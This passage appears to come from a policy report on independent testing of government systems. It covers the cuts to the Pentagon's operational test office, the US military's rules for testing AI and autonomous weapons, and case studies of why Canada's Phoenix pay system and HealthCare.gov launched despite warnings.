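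Hegseth's argument about delay is reasonable in principle, but his memo did not estimate how much delay DOT&E had caused. Senator Warren's office complained that by May 2026 the department had still provided no analysis to justify the cuts. The argument about duplication is weaker, because an independent check always duplicates some of the work it checks. Accepting more risk also requires knowing what the risk is. A commander who knows that a radio fails in heavy rain can plan for it, but without a realistic test the fault may first appear in combat.

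The table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. GAO's briefing slides, as cited by Senator Warren's office, give a higher starting figure of 126. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reported that 106 of those posts were filled. The office lost between 66% and 76% of its authorised civilian posts, depending on the starting figure, before regaining some.

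The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. According to Military Times, GAO found that some of the programmes removed had finished testing, some had merged with other programmes and the department had cancelled others. DOT&E decided that it no longer needed to oversee some of the others. The XM7 rifle stayed on the list for live-fire tests but came off it for operational tests, after DOT&E had reported the rifle's reliability problem.

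The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the department had stopped its contract with the research centre that managed the data. Any government evaluator that relies on a contractor to manage its data runs the same risk.

The largest gap is in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track for building prototypes and getting new equipment into use. In February 2026, DOT&E's list included 15 of roughly 110 programmes on this track, even though Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. DOT&E staff feared that the services could choose the fast track to avoid tests. Military Times points out that GAO found a higher risk of hidden faults but no confirmed case of one reaching troops.

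The cuts also exposed limits to the Director's independence. Hegseth could not appoint a permanent Director, but he named Carroll Quade, a Navy test official, to perform the duties. Quade was still doing so when the annual report, due by 31 January, came out in March 2026. By the end of July, all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to Senator Warren's office. The law requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version but does not require its publication. It should, because the office depends on publicity.

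In December 2025 Congress amended section 139. The Secretary must now request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties, and must fund contracts with federally supported research centres that help the office. Senator Warren's office says the department is not meeting these requirements. The amendment did not set a minimum budget or staff, so the Secretary has considerable room to decide what is enough.

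### The Pentagon's rules for testing AI

In June 2026 President Trump told the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The Pentagon already had rules for testing some AI systems. The best known is *DoDD 3000.09* (Department of Defense, 2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

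The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* summarises the Pentagon's testing requirements. A weapon must stay within the limits its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for further input. It must be robust enough to make failures unlikely and limit their damage. If how it operates changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. Few AI rules address changes after purchase so directly. A drone that recognised tanks reliably in March would need new tests if retraining in April changed how it recognised them.

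Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. This gives those officials a veto, which DOT&E lacks. However, Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive most of the review for urgent military need. The department said at the time that no weapon had been required to go through the review.

The directive's categories depend on how the military uses a weapon as well as what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, a US defence company. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own, but an operator makes the final decision to attack, so in practice the military treats them as semi-autonomous. A change of policy could move such a drone into a stricter category even if its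 software stayed the same. Evidence of how well it finds targets for a human to approve would be of little use in predicting how often it would attack the wrong ones without that approval.

Two other documents cover more than weapons that select targets. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets responsibilities and procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Douglas Schmidt, then the Director, approved it less than six months before the cuts. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier developmental stage. It comes from the department's research and engineering side because DOT&E can only advise at that stage.

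The department also has a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, set up in 2022 to spread the use of data and AI. The office develops testing tools and guidance, but it also buys AI. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It lacks the separation from acquisition that section 139 gives DOT&E, though its technical advice may still be excellent.

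DOT&E itself seems short of people for this work. Its latest annual report discusses AI largely as something its testers need to prepare for. The office calls for experts in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risks of AI systems, and for realistic simulated ranges for testing autonomous systems. It also plans to study which emerging-technology skills the test workforce lacks after recent cuts. According to Military Times, the units abolished in the 2025 reorganisation included one that handled policy and emerging technologies.

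### An exemption for new software

Section 218 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 affects DOT&E more than any other provision in the act, though it does not mention AI. It creates an alternative testing pathway for programmes that the Secretary designates, and for any programme "relating to software and covered hardware" that began on or after 18 December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) covers the act's subtitle on AI.

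Programmes on this pathway do not need the usual master plan for testing or the initial operational test that section 4171 requires. Instead, the service writes a single strategy that combines developmental and operational testing, and can change the details as results come in. DOT&E can no longer insist on a particular test or approve tests in advance, but it gets unrestricted access to the raw test data throughout the system's life, and the government must own those data. The pathway's text covers new software programmes without waiting for the Secretary to designate them, although a commentary in War on the Rocks describes their access to the pathway as not guaranteed.

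Congress has given DOT&E more access to data but taken away much of its power to choose the tests. Continuous access is useful for AI because it could show that an update had made a system worse, while a single operational test gives evidence about only one configuration. However, the data cover only the environments that somebody chose to test. DOT&E's approvals often come with conditions about missing environments, including arctic and tropical ones. If a service tested an AI targeting system only in the desert, DOT&E could now point out the gap, but it could not require a winter test before the trials began.

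This approach would work better if testers joined programmes early. In December 2025, GAO found that the department's policies for its software track included some good practices, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly with user feedback. The policies for major programmes and the middle tier largely did not, although those two tracks account for most weapons spending. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the department fully accepted seven. By August 2026 it had carried out none, according to Senator Warren's office.

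The rules that bear on AI have very different legal force, and several were under revision in 2026.

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 139 and 4171 of Title 10 | Operational tests of major programmes, with or without AI | Law in force |
| Section 218 of the fiscal 2026 act | New software programmes and others that the Secretary designates | Law in force, with detailed guidance due by mid-June 2026 |
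| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | 2023 edition; a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days in mid-2026 |
| Manual 5000.101 | Operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems | Took effect in December 2024; DOT&E announced an overhaul of testing manuals in March 2026 |
| Guidebook on AI-enabled systems | Developmental tests | Advice only |

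Congress considered further changes for fiscal 2027. Bill Sponsor's copy of the Senate bill includes a section on improving the alternative pathway, and the House bill includes one on DOT&E's deputy directors. The House Armed Services Committee also proposed creating a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and updating the policy on autonomous systems.

### Which AI purchases fall outside DOT&E's list

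DOT&E puts a system on its oversight list if it is expensive enough to be a major programme, if Congress or the department's leaders take a strong interest in it, or if it provides a critical combat capability. An important change to an existing weapon also counts. DOT&E's annual report covers some systems that are not weapons, including the Army's pay and personnel system and the department's health records, so a large AI system for calculating soldiers' pay could qualify.

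The Pentagon's independent testing probably would not cover a chatbot licence for office staff, because it costs too little to count as a major programme and has no direct role in combat. The licence may still come under the White House's general rules on buying AI. Cost is a poor guide to risk here. A model that summarises medical files for every military hospital might cost far less than one fighter jet and still affect the care of thousands of people.

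Just Security finds it unclear how Directive 3000.09, which concerns weapon systems, applies to AI agents that combine incoming information and propose courses of action to commanders. If the software recommends a target and an officer approves it, the missile may count as semi-autonomous or not autonomous at all, while the software may fall outside the directive. DOT&E can still add such software to its list, because section 139 lets the Director designate a programme as major whatever it costs. But the office has at most about half the civilian posts it had before the cuts, so it has good reason to use that power sparingly.

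A service can use its own test agency to test AI that is not on the list, and that testing may be thorough. But no one outside the service has to approve the test plan, and Congress may never see the results.

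## Why did no reviewer stop Canada's Phoenix pay system?

DOT&E can at least report its findings to Congress before a weapon goes into full production. No evaluator had a comparable right to be heard when Canada's federal government replaced its payroll software with a system called Phoenix. Phoenix went live in early 2016 with serious known faults, and a year later about half of all federal employees had an error in their pay. Two consultancies had examined the project shortly before launch. One recommended going ahead, while the other warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. Nobody passed that warning on to the official who headed the department responsible.

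### What the government wanted

In 2009 the government set out to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 people in 101 departments and agencies. The federal payroll is about C$22 billion a year. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department that administers federal pay, chose PeopleSoft, a commercial software product. In June 2011 the department hired IBM, the only bidder, to adapt it to more than 80,000 pay rules.

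A second project moved the pay work of 46 departments to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Pay advisers correct mistakes and enter changes such as promotions and parental leave. The government planned to replace about 1,200 adviser positions with 460 advisers and 90 support staff, because it expected Phoenix to automate much of the work. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the two projects had a budget of C$310 million, including C$155 million to build and launch the software. The government expected to save about C$70 million a year, starting in the year of the launch.

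### Cutting the system to fit the budget

In spring 2012 IBM estimated that Phoenix would cost C$274 million to build and launch, 77% more than the budget. The three executives in charge of Phoenix did not ask for more money from the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that approves spending. Officials later said they had not expected to get it, according to *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, a study the government commissioned from the consultancy Goss Gilroy in 2017. Other projects had asked for more money at the time and received it.

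Instead, the executives worked with IBM to shrink the project. They removed or deferred more than 100 pay functions, planned to leave some functions untested, and assigned fewer people to the work. They also cut the gap between the two launch waves from seven months to two. Goss Gilroy adds that they dropped funding to help departments adapt, leaving each department to manage the change itself.

One of the deferred functions would have automatically processed some retroactive pay, such as acting pay, the higher rate an employee earns while standing in for a superior. Managers usually sent in the paperwork afterwards, and more than half of the government's pay transactions were at least 60 days old. Without automation, advisers would have to process many of these by hand. The executives still kept the savings target, which depended on needing fewer advisers.

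The job cuts went ahead too. In October 2014, four months after IBM and the department had finished the design, more than 700 advisers received notice that their positions would end on 1 April 2016. Many found other work before then. By July 2015 the department knew that each adviser in Miramichi could handle about 150 employees' files. Advisers had averaged 184 before the move, and the plan required 400 once Phoenix was running.

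### Tests without a pilot

The department ran more than 16,000 test scripts, which showed that Phoenix could process most pay transactions, either automatically or with a manual workaround. These tests were useful verification, but Goss Gilroy found that they did not reproduce the conditions advisers would face, such as late data or one employee with several pay problems at once. Six departments took part in the final tests by pay advisers, which used 207 scripts. These tests mostly left out the hardest cases, including seasonal and part-time staff, and the department never completed them.

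The Auditor General checked 111 of the 984 functions that the department had identified as necessary for the launch. Thirty were missing from Phoenix. A fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests, and the department had not retested them. It had also not tested the system as a whole.

The best chance to stop Phoenix was a pilot at Natural Resources Canada, planned for July 2015, while the old system was still paying everyone. The executives cancelled it in June because Phoenix had major defects and was unstable, and because rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch. A few months later they postponed the launch anyway, from October and December 2015 to February and April 2016, but did not bring back the pilot.

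According to Goss Gilroy's timeline, the department replaced the pilot with parallel pay runs of its own. An internal comparison can show whether two systems calculate the same pay from the same data, but not whether another department's staff will enter the right data on time.

Phoenix went live on 24 February 2016 for 120,000 employees in 34 departments and agencies, and on 21 April for the other 170,000. The department had finished its contingency plan less than two weeks before the first wave. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problem.

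### What the reviewers could see

The checks before launch differed in who controlled them and how much they could examine.

| Check | Who arranged it | What it covered | What it found | Who received the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.i. Systems review, January 2016 | The department delivering Phoenix | Readiness of the system, based on interviews with project staff only | Weak contingency plans, security risks and doubts about future upgrades; recommended launch | The department |
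| Gartner review, February 2016 | The Treasury Board Secretariat, the board's civil service staff | Readiness of the departments that would use Phoenix | A critical risk of late or inaccurate pay; recommended a gradual launch | The Secretariat, which sent it to the department before launch |
| Departments' checklists, January 2016 | The department delivering Phoenix | Each department's own preparations | Mismatched data, with hundreds of people at risk of wrong or missing pay | The department, whose summary reports rated departments as ready |
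| Internal audit | The department's own auditors | Four planned audits of Phoenix | Nothing, because the auditors did none of them | The deputy minister should have received the findings |

S.i. Systems was an outside company, but it had no managerial independence. The Phoenix executives helped write its interview questions and approved the list of people it could interview. It also reviewed the project before the department had finished testing, although Treasury Board guidance, which predates Canada's rules on automated decisions, recommended finishing development first. The company listed serious concerns but still concluded that the project "should proceed to the next phase", according to a letter from the deputy minister quoted in a parliamentary hearing (openparliament.ca). By contrast, the reviewers of HealthCare.gov, the US health insurance website, warned of trouble, but the site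 launched anyway.

Goss Gilroy counted three independent reviews at formal decision points in the Phoenix project, all of which recommended moving to the next phase. The reviews followed Treasury Board policy, but the reviewers concentrated on technology and consulted only project managers in the department. Requiring a review achieves little if the programme office can decide whom the reviewers consult.

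Gartner was much better placed, because the Secretariat had hired it after departments raised concerns. It advised starting with a few departments whose pay was relatively simple, and running the old system alongside Phoenix as a backup. But Gartner delivered its report 13 days before launch and had no power to delay the launch. The executives had not accepted an invitation to take part until late January, and the Auditor General found that they did not consider the report's findings before going live.

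The deputy minister's letter also stated that no outside consultant had advised against implementing Phoenix. That is only narrowly true. Gartner did not advise the government to abandon Phoenix, but it recommended a different launch from the one the department carried out.

### How the news reached the top

The Auditor General concluded that Phoenix had no oversight independent of its managers, and that the deputy minister, the civil servant who runs the department, got all information about Phoenix from the project's three executives. One of these executives, or someone reporting to one, chaired 10 of the project's 11 committees. The other committee included two or three members from private companies, but the executives also took part in it and passed its advice on to the deputy minister.

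The Treasury Board Secretariat had its own unit for overseeing large technology projects. The government's chief information officer represented the Secretariat on the senior project committee but attended fewer than a quarter of the meetings, and stand-ins rarely raised concerns. People whom Goss Gilroy interviewed also described a culture in which officials played down bad news when briefing their superiors. Goss Gilroy gathered these recollections after the failure, so some may be self-serving, but they fit the documents the auditors examined.

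In January 2016, 14 departments and agencies told the department responsible for Phoenix that they had significant concerns, including about incomplete and unsuccessful tests. On 29 January, officials briefed more than 30 deputy and associate deputy ministers from across government. The officials acknowledged more than 100 defects but said staff could work around them manually. They also warned that a delay would leave too little money and too few advisers to keep the old system running. The meeting was advisory, so the deputies, whose staff would go unpaid, had no formal power to object.

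On 18 February the executives told their deputy minister that everything was ready. They left the significant problems they knew about out of their briefing documents and did not pass on Gartner's warnings. Nobody recorded a decision to go live, but the Auditor General found that the executives had, in effect, made it themselves.

The auditors doubted that the executives fully understood how bad the problems were, so the executives may not have deliberately concealed them. An evaluator who could brief the deputy minister directly would have bypassed the managers, whether they had hidden the problems or misjudged them.

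### The harm and the bill

The pay centre in Miramichi had about 95,600 outstanding pay requests just before Phoenix launched. By June 2017 it had 494,500, affecting more than 150,000 people, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). Employees waited more than three months on average, and about 49,000 had waited over a year. Across the government, 51,000 people were owed a total of C$228 million, or about C$4,500 each. Another 59,000 had been overpaid a total of C$295 million and would have to repay it. In the auditors' sample, 62% of employees received the wrong pay at least once in the year to March 2017.

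The department first estimated that repairs would cost C$540 million over three years, but the auditors expected the true cost to be much higher, according to rdnewsNOW's *Highlights from the fall 2017 report of auditor general Michael Ferguson* (2017). Even the first estimate was more than four times the C$119 million gap between IBM's price and the budget. The cuts were clearly a false economy, although paying IBM's full price would not necessarily have produced a working system.

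Phoenix had cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars by the time of the Auditor General's 2018 report, and the cost has grown since because the department was still clearing the backlog in 2026. The public may not see the final total. The Public Service Alliance of Canada, a union representing federal workers, objects in *Don't hide the cost of Phoenix* to a Treasury Board recommendation to stop publishing the costs.

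### What would an independent test have caught?

In an operational test, experienced advisers would have used Phoenix for several complete pay cycles, with real records from several departments. The test would very likely have exposed a fault that the department discovered only after launch. Entering certain data while Phoenix was calculating pay caused errors, so the department had to keep advisers out of parts of the system for about five of every ten working days. A script that checks one transaction at a time could easily miss this fault.

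Comparing Phoenix's results with the old system's would also have revealed many of the errors in the transferred data. The executives already knew about the missing retroactive functions, but a timed test would have shown how much work the manual workarounds added. That extra work mattered because about a quarter of the requests outstanding in June 2017 concerned acting pay.

The choice of test site would have made a difference. Phoenix could not automatically process the complicated shift rules for correctional officers, Coast Guard crews and nurses. They are among the groups that make up almost 10% of federal staff. The cancelled pilot was planned for Natural Resources Canada, which runs neither prisons nor the Coast Guard, so it might have gone well and still missed this problem. An independent evaluator would have needed the power to add a department with a difficult payroll.

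Some of Phoenix's problems came from how departments worked. The system was designed to receive information about new employees on their first day, but in early 2017 departments were sending it 8 to 10 days late on average. A software test would have missed this delay if the project team had prepared the data on time, but an operational test would probably have caught it if departments' own staff had submitted the information as they usually did.

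Reviewers could have found the shortage of advisers without testing the software. The pay centre in Miramichi was due to handle 184,000 employees' files. At 150 files per adviser, that would take more than 1,200 advisers, roughly the number of positions the government was eliminating. The plan could work only if Phoenix more than doubled each adviser's output from the start, when many advisers were new to the job. A pilot with one department might have hidden the problem, since the centre could have given that department's files extra attention.

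The backlog in Miramichi had also more than doubled in the year before launch, partly because departments were still transferring files. So Phoenix would have started with a serious backlog even with perfect software. An evaluator limited to the software would have missed this, which is a good reason to let evaluators examine the whole service, including staffing.

The Auditor General said only that independent information could have changed the decision to launch Phoenix. By January 2016 the advisers' notices were about to take effect, and withdrawing them would have required an exception to agreements with the unions. The government had therefore made delay difficult before it knew whether Phoenix worked. A bad result in mid-2015, delivered straight to the deputy minister, would probably have been enough to postpone or shrink the launch. It would have been more effective if the government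 had promised to keep the advisers until Phoenix passed.

### Testing the replacement

In 2021, the government chose to assess Dayforce, a commercial cloud system that combines personnel records and pay. A study completed in 2023 found it viable but identified 90 gaps between the product and the government's needs. Eighteen of these gaps were complex enough to require policy changes, negotiations over collective agreements or custom software, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Health Check on the Human Resources and Pay Feasibility Project* (2026).

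The new plan answers many of the criticisms of Phoenix. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Lessons Learned and Applied to HR and Pay Transformation* (2026) describes a pilot with three organisations in 2027, followed by a launch in four waves over four years. Staff in each organisation will test the system. Before an organisation switches, the department will compare pay results over several pay periods, and their accuracy will count towards the go-live decision. The department is also designing a way to return to the old systems if Dayforce fails. The plans are good, but as of 2026 neither the pilot nor the pay comparison had taken place.

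Internal auditors are more involved this time. The Government of Canada's *Audit of Payroll Validation* covers how the department validated pay when it moved Phoenix's database in October 2024. Internal auditors also advised the Dayforce team during its feasibility project, but they could not assess the reported quality for three of the 17 areas of work whose results they examined. Two of these were the first departments' plans for reducing their backlogs and preparing for the switch. The lack of evidence in those two areas is worrying, given what happened in Miramichi.

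The department has also arranged outside assessments, and senior officials from other parts of government sit on the project's committees. But the department describes the committees as advisory, and its published plan does not name any outside reviewer who could block a launch. The project's sponsor is an associate deputy minister in the same department that delivered Phoenix.

Schedule pressure has already returned, because the department wants to reduce the risks of running Phoenix and Dayforce at the same time. It acknowledges that compressing the schedule makes delays and extra costs more likely. The Phoenix executives cut functions in 2012 instead of asking for more time or money, but the department says it could ask for more this time.

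## Why did HealthCare.gov launch after its reviewers had warned of trouble?

Gartner's warning about Phoenix never reached the official who headed the department, but some of the warnings about HealthCare.gov, the US federal health insurance website, did reach the head of the responsible agency. The site still began to fail within two hours of its launch on 1 October 2013, and only six people managed to choose an insurance plan that day.

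The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a case study of the project in February 2016. Its staff interviewed 86 people and searched about 2.5 million documents. They counted 18 documented warnings between July 2011 and July 2013, all detailed and formally submitted to senior leaders or project managers.

### A project without a leader

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required an insurance marketplace in every state, where people could compare private plans, apply for subsidies and enrol. The federal government had to run the marketplace for any state that did not build its own. Some officials expected as few as eight states to rely on the federal marketplace, but 36 did in the first year.

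CMS, the HHS agency that also runs Medicaid, took over the project in January 2011. It hired CGI Federal to build the core of the system. Another company, QSSI, built the account registration system and a hub that checked applicants' details against federal records. CMS tried to coordinate the work under all 60 contracts itself, although few of its staff had integrated a project of this size.

CMS had split the work among a policy division, a technical division and a contracts office. Staff named four different divisions when the inspectors asked which one had led the project. The White House's chief information officer had seen this problem in late 2011 and recommended appointing a chief executive.

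Nobody stopped the policy staff from changing the requirements. According to GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014), the money committed to CGI Federal's work grew from $56 million in September 2011 to more than $209 million in February 2014, mainly because of new and changing requirements. Starting in February 2012, CGI Federal used its weekly status reports to tell CMS staff about the resulting delays. Its managers later said they had kept to the usual chain of command but should have gone directly to the head of CMS.

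### The warnings of 2013

CMS and HHS had both received good advice from firms they hired. TurningPoint Global Solutions, hired by CMS, wrote 11 highly critical technical reports in 2012 and 2013. In early 2013 the HHS Secretary hired the consultancy McKinsey to review how CMS was managing the project. The table combines accounts from the HHS Office of Inspector General, GAO and witnesses before Congress.

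| When in 2013 | Who found what | Who was told | What was done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | McKinsey reviewed the project's management and recommended improvements | Senior CMS officials, including the head of the agency | CMS put its chief operating officer in charge, but did not announce this or define the job |
| February and April | TurningPoint found many coding defects, then listed ten top risks, including poor planning for the number of users | CMS technical staff | Little formal corrective action |
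| July | CMS technical staff found 105 defects in a simple tool for creating accounts early | CMS's technical, policy and communications offices | CMS cut planned features and added 60 staff to the 51 already on the project |
| August | CMS officials found poor code, inadequate testing and a missing deliverable | CGI Federal, in a letter threatening to withhold fees | CMS withdrew the letter a day later |
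| September | Security testers could not complete their assessment of the core system | Senior technology officials at CMS and HHS | The head of CMS authorised the system for six months |
| 26 September | CMS technical officials found that the site could support far fewer simultaneous users than planned | The hosting company that day, and the head of CMS within days | The hosting company more than doubled the computing capacity |

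McKinsey told senior officials that the project was badly managed, and TurningPoint told technical staff that the code was bad. The deputy chief information officer, who led the technical work, said the technical staff had not known about McKinsey's findings. An official who had read both sets of reports would have had a much better idea of how far behind the project was.

TurningPoint was technically independent of CGI Federal, but its reports went to the people responsible for delivering the website. Many of those people had stopped passing on bad news. Some expected to succeed in the end and saw no point in causing alarm, while others were too busy to brief executives. HHS's technology leaders asked CMS for more information that summer and did not get it.

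Senior officials also missed a more obvious sign. A month before the launch, they asked CGI Federal for a live demonstration of the insurance application, but the company showed them still pictures instead. One CMS official compared this to test-driving a Ferrari by looking at photographs. CGI Federal later gave two successful live demonstrations, but showing the site to a few officials could not test how it would handle many users at once.

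CMS was unwilling to put much pressure on its vendor, CGI Federal. GAO found that the contracting officer withdrew the August letter after learning that the chief operating officer preferred another approach. CMS decided to work alongside the company and meet the launch date. The contract also gave CMS little leverage, because the agency had to pay CGI Federal's allowable costs whether or not the system was finished.

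### Who decided to go live?

CMS had a procedure that could have stopped the launch. It required a governance board to approve each of four milestone reviews before work moved on, but GAO found no evidence that the board had approved any of them. CMS postponed the last one, the operational readiness review, from March to September 2013. It then held only part of that review, while developers were still building and testing the system.

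The components arrived too late for CMS to complete an end-to-end test, in which testers follow a user's whole path through all the connected systems. The technical team prioritized launching on time over testing, and one official described the launch itself as the test.

The security procedure was harder to avoid, because federal guidelines require a senior official to accept responsibility for a system's risks by signing an authorisation to operate. At CMS this was normally the chief information officer, Tony Trenkle. Teresa Fryer, the agency's chief information security officer, advised him on the risks but could not refuse authorisation herself.

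Fryer testified under oath at a House Oversight Committee hearing in January 2014, recorded in *HHS' Own Security Concerns About HealthCare.gov* (2014). She said the testers had examined parts of the system in separate environments but could not test it as a whole. Fryer recommended that CMS deny authorisation. Trenkle shared her concerns and did not sign.

On 24 September Fryer wrote in a draft memo that there was "no confidence" that the system would protect personal information. She never finished or sent it, because Trenkle had begun drafting his own memo on the decision. She also never briefed Marilyn Tavenner, the CMS Administrator. However, the HHS Office of Inspector General found that Tavenner, Trenkle and the chief operating officer had discussed who should sign. They decided that someone more senior than Trenkle should do so, given Fryer's concerns and the project's high profile.

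Tavenner signed a six-month authorisation on 27 September, with conditions that included continuous monitoring and a full security assessment within 90 days of the launch. Testers completed that assessment on 18 December and left no serious findings open. Fryer said she would now recommend a new authorisation. As of the January hearing, officials knew of no successful attack on the site.

The site ran for 11 weeks before anyone had tested its security fully, so this good result does not prove that Tavenner was right in September. But her decision had a named owner, conditions and an expiry date, unlike the decision that the website was ready for the public.

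The security process was also vulnerable to pressure. *Behind the Curtain of the HealthCare.gov Rollout* (2014), by the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority, quotes a CMS official who wanted to "hit the pause button" on a critical assessment by MITRE, an outside security tester. The Republicans took this as an attempt to change the findings. In the quoted email, the official asks only for a delay and an internal meeting, but also worries that the assessment might become public. Even a delay is a problem when officials are about to decide whether to launch. An evaluator with managerial independence would not need the agency's permission to issue its findings.

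### The first day and the repair

About 250,000 people were using HealthCare.gov at once on 1 October, five times as many as the government had planned for. The White House's chief technology officer blamed the site's problems on the traffic, but CMS soon found underlying faults.

The account system was the worst bottleneck at first. QSSI said it had expected visitors to be able to browse plans without an account, using a tool that CMS postponed shortly before the launch. CMS officials later said that this tool would have required an account anyway. Trenkle had given the account system a full three-year security authorisation in March, but this did not show that the system could handle the traffic.

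The bottleneck kept engineers from seeing worse problems in CGI Federal's part of the system. In some cases, the software queried the database more than 100 times to complete an operation that needed one or two queries.

By the end of October, 26,794 people had enrolled through the federal site, according to Ballotpedia's *Healthcare.gov website rollout*. State exchanges brought the total to 106,185. The administration had expected 500,000 in the first month.

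On 22 October HHS announced a new leader for the repair, and engineers from technology companies joined the staff. They improved the existing code instead of starting again. CMS made QSSI responsible for coordinating all the contractors, a role that people inside and outside the agency had been suggesting since 2011. CMS also brought policy and technical staff together in one command centre and bought tools to monitor the whole site. One engineer recalled that, until then, the team had often found out from CNN that the site was down.

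The site was working 42% of the time in early November and more than 90% by the end of the month. About 1.2 million people had chosen a plan by 28 December, and 5.4 million had by the end of the first enrolment period. The speed of the recovery suggests that poor management had caused much of the trouble, as the reviewers had said. The repair team's first changes included adding a single leader and a coordinator for the contractors.

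The estimated value of six main contracts rose from $464 million to $824 million by early 2014, though some of the increase paid for new work. CMS paid CGI Federal for hours spent correcting defects. GAO reported that CMS withheld only about $267,000 in fees from the company, around 2% of the $12.5 million in fees it paid.

### Oregon's repeated warnings

Oregon built its own exchange, Cover Oregon. The state hired a quality-assurance firm that reported high risk month after month, but the website failed anyway. Oregon began using HealthCare.gov for the second enrolment period, which opened in November 2014.

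The House Oversight Committee Democratic staff's *Oracle Was Primary Cause of Oregon's Failed Health Insurance Exchange Website* (2016) mainly blamed Oracle, the state's contractor. This is one party's view of a bitter dispute. Even if Oracle's work was as poor as the Democrats believed, that does not explain why the state carried on after so many warnings.

One likely reason is that a monthly risk rating does not require anyone to act. Officials can agree with it and continue with the same plan. A rating that never changes also becomes easier to ignore, and at CMS negative reports became so common that they no longer alarmed people. A high rating would have been harder to ignore if the contract had tied it to a consequence, such as requiring a written answer from the head of the agency or halting payments to the vendor.

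### Three ways a warning fails

Sometimes nobody finds the fault before launch. CMS discovered the repeated database requests, for example, only after 1 October. The limits of the account system probably went unnoticed too. QSSI had misunderstood how people would enter the site, and an end-to-end test with a realistic number of users would very likely have revealed the mistake. To prevent this kind of failure, evaluators need access to the complete system and enough time to test it.

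In other cases, someone finds the fault but the person who decides doesn't hear about it. TurningPoint's findings stayed with CMS's technical staff, much as Gartner's stayed with the Phoenix executives. More testing would not have helped here. TurningPoint needed the right to send its reports to Tavenner and the HHS Secretary, whether or not the technical staff agreed.

The third possibility is that the decision-maker knows about the fault and accepts it. Tavenner did this when she authorised a system whose security tests were incomplete. Accepting a risk can be reasonable, and an evaluator that has told the right person has done its job. But if the risk is too great for one official to accept, someone else needs the power to delay or block the launch.

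Tavenner received McKinsey's advice, and senior officials knew that the project was late, but the inspectors concluded that they never grasped how bad things were, so they did not knowingly accept a launch in which only six people could enrol. A warning has to state the consequences in terms that a non-specialist can use. An estimate of how many applicants will be unable to finish is much more useful to an Administrator than "high number of coding defects".

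The load test on 26 September showed that the site was short of capacity. Officials reported the shortage and acted on it within days, and technical staff then told Tavenner that capacity was no longer a critical problem. They had fixed the fault they had found, but had too little time left to learn how the whole site would behave under a heavy load.

### Did the deadline leave officials any choice?

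The law did not require officials to launch on 1 October despite the reviewers' warnings, although some CMS staff and contractors believed that it set this date. The Affordable Care Act required the marketplaces to be in place by 1 January 2014. HHS had chosen 1 October in its own regulation to give people time to compare plans and insurers time to process their choices.

HHS could have changed its regulation to delay the launch, but millions of people needed insurance and had only a few months to sign up. Officials also feared that a delay would help members of Congress who wanted to repeal the law. The dispute over the law was so bitter that a late launch might have done it serious political damage, though the failed launch also did a lot of damage.

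The inspectors found that CMS's leaders never formally discussed a delay in 2013. CMS had delayed a launch before, opening the website for Medicare's prescription drug benefit three weeks late in 2005. A two-month delay would have been much harder to manage, but the public had no reliable site until December anyway. Nearly all of the 1.2 million people who had chosen a plan by late December did so after October.

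That comparison slightly overstates the case for delay. The repair was quick partly because the failure was public, which brought in outside engineers and made the website the government's top priority. If CMS had quietly postponed the launch, the same managers might have spent two more months on the same plan.

A limited launch was the better option, and Frank Baitman, the chief information officer of HHS, raised the idea at a meeting in September. Nextgov's *Issa report paints picture of strife, factionalism in run-up to HealthCare.gov launch* (2014), which summarises the Republican report, says that HHS technology leaders considered pushing for one but were rebuffed. But Baitman told Congress that he had offered the idea for discussion, based on his experience in the private sector, and did not know enough about the system to recommend it.

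CMS could have opened the site to a few states first, or invited people to apply in groups, and still met the October date in some form. Either approach would have limited the number of visitors and exposed the bottleneck in the account system while it affected thousands of people instead of hundreds of thousands. After the repair, the HHS Office of Inspector General reported, the site could handle more than 35,000 simultaneous users without crashing. It had 49,156 on the December deadline day, about a fifth of the 250,000 who arrived on the first day. By December, CMS was limiting traffic in a similar way, holding visitors in an online waiting room when the site was full.

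By the last week of September, the deadline left officials no time to rebuild anything. It was a much weaker excuse earlier in the year, when McKinsey and TurningPoint had already reported and CMS could still have planned a smaller launch and a proper backup. When the site went down in October, CMS's contingency plan was paper applications with help from a call centre.

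## What has happened when governments bought automated systems with and without independent tests?

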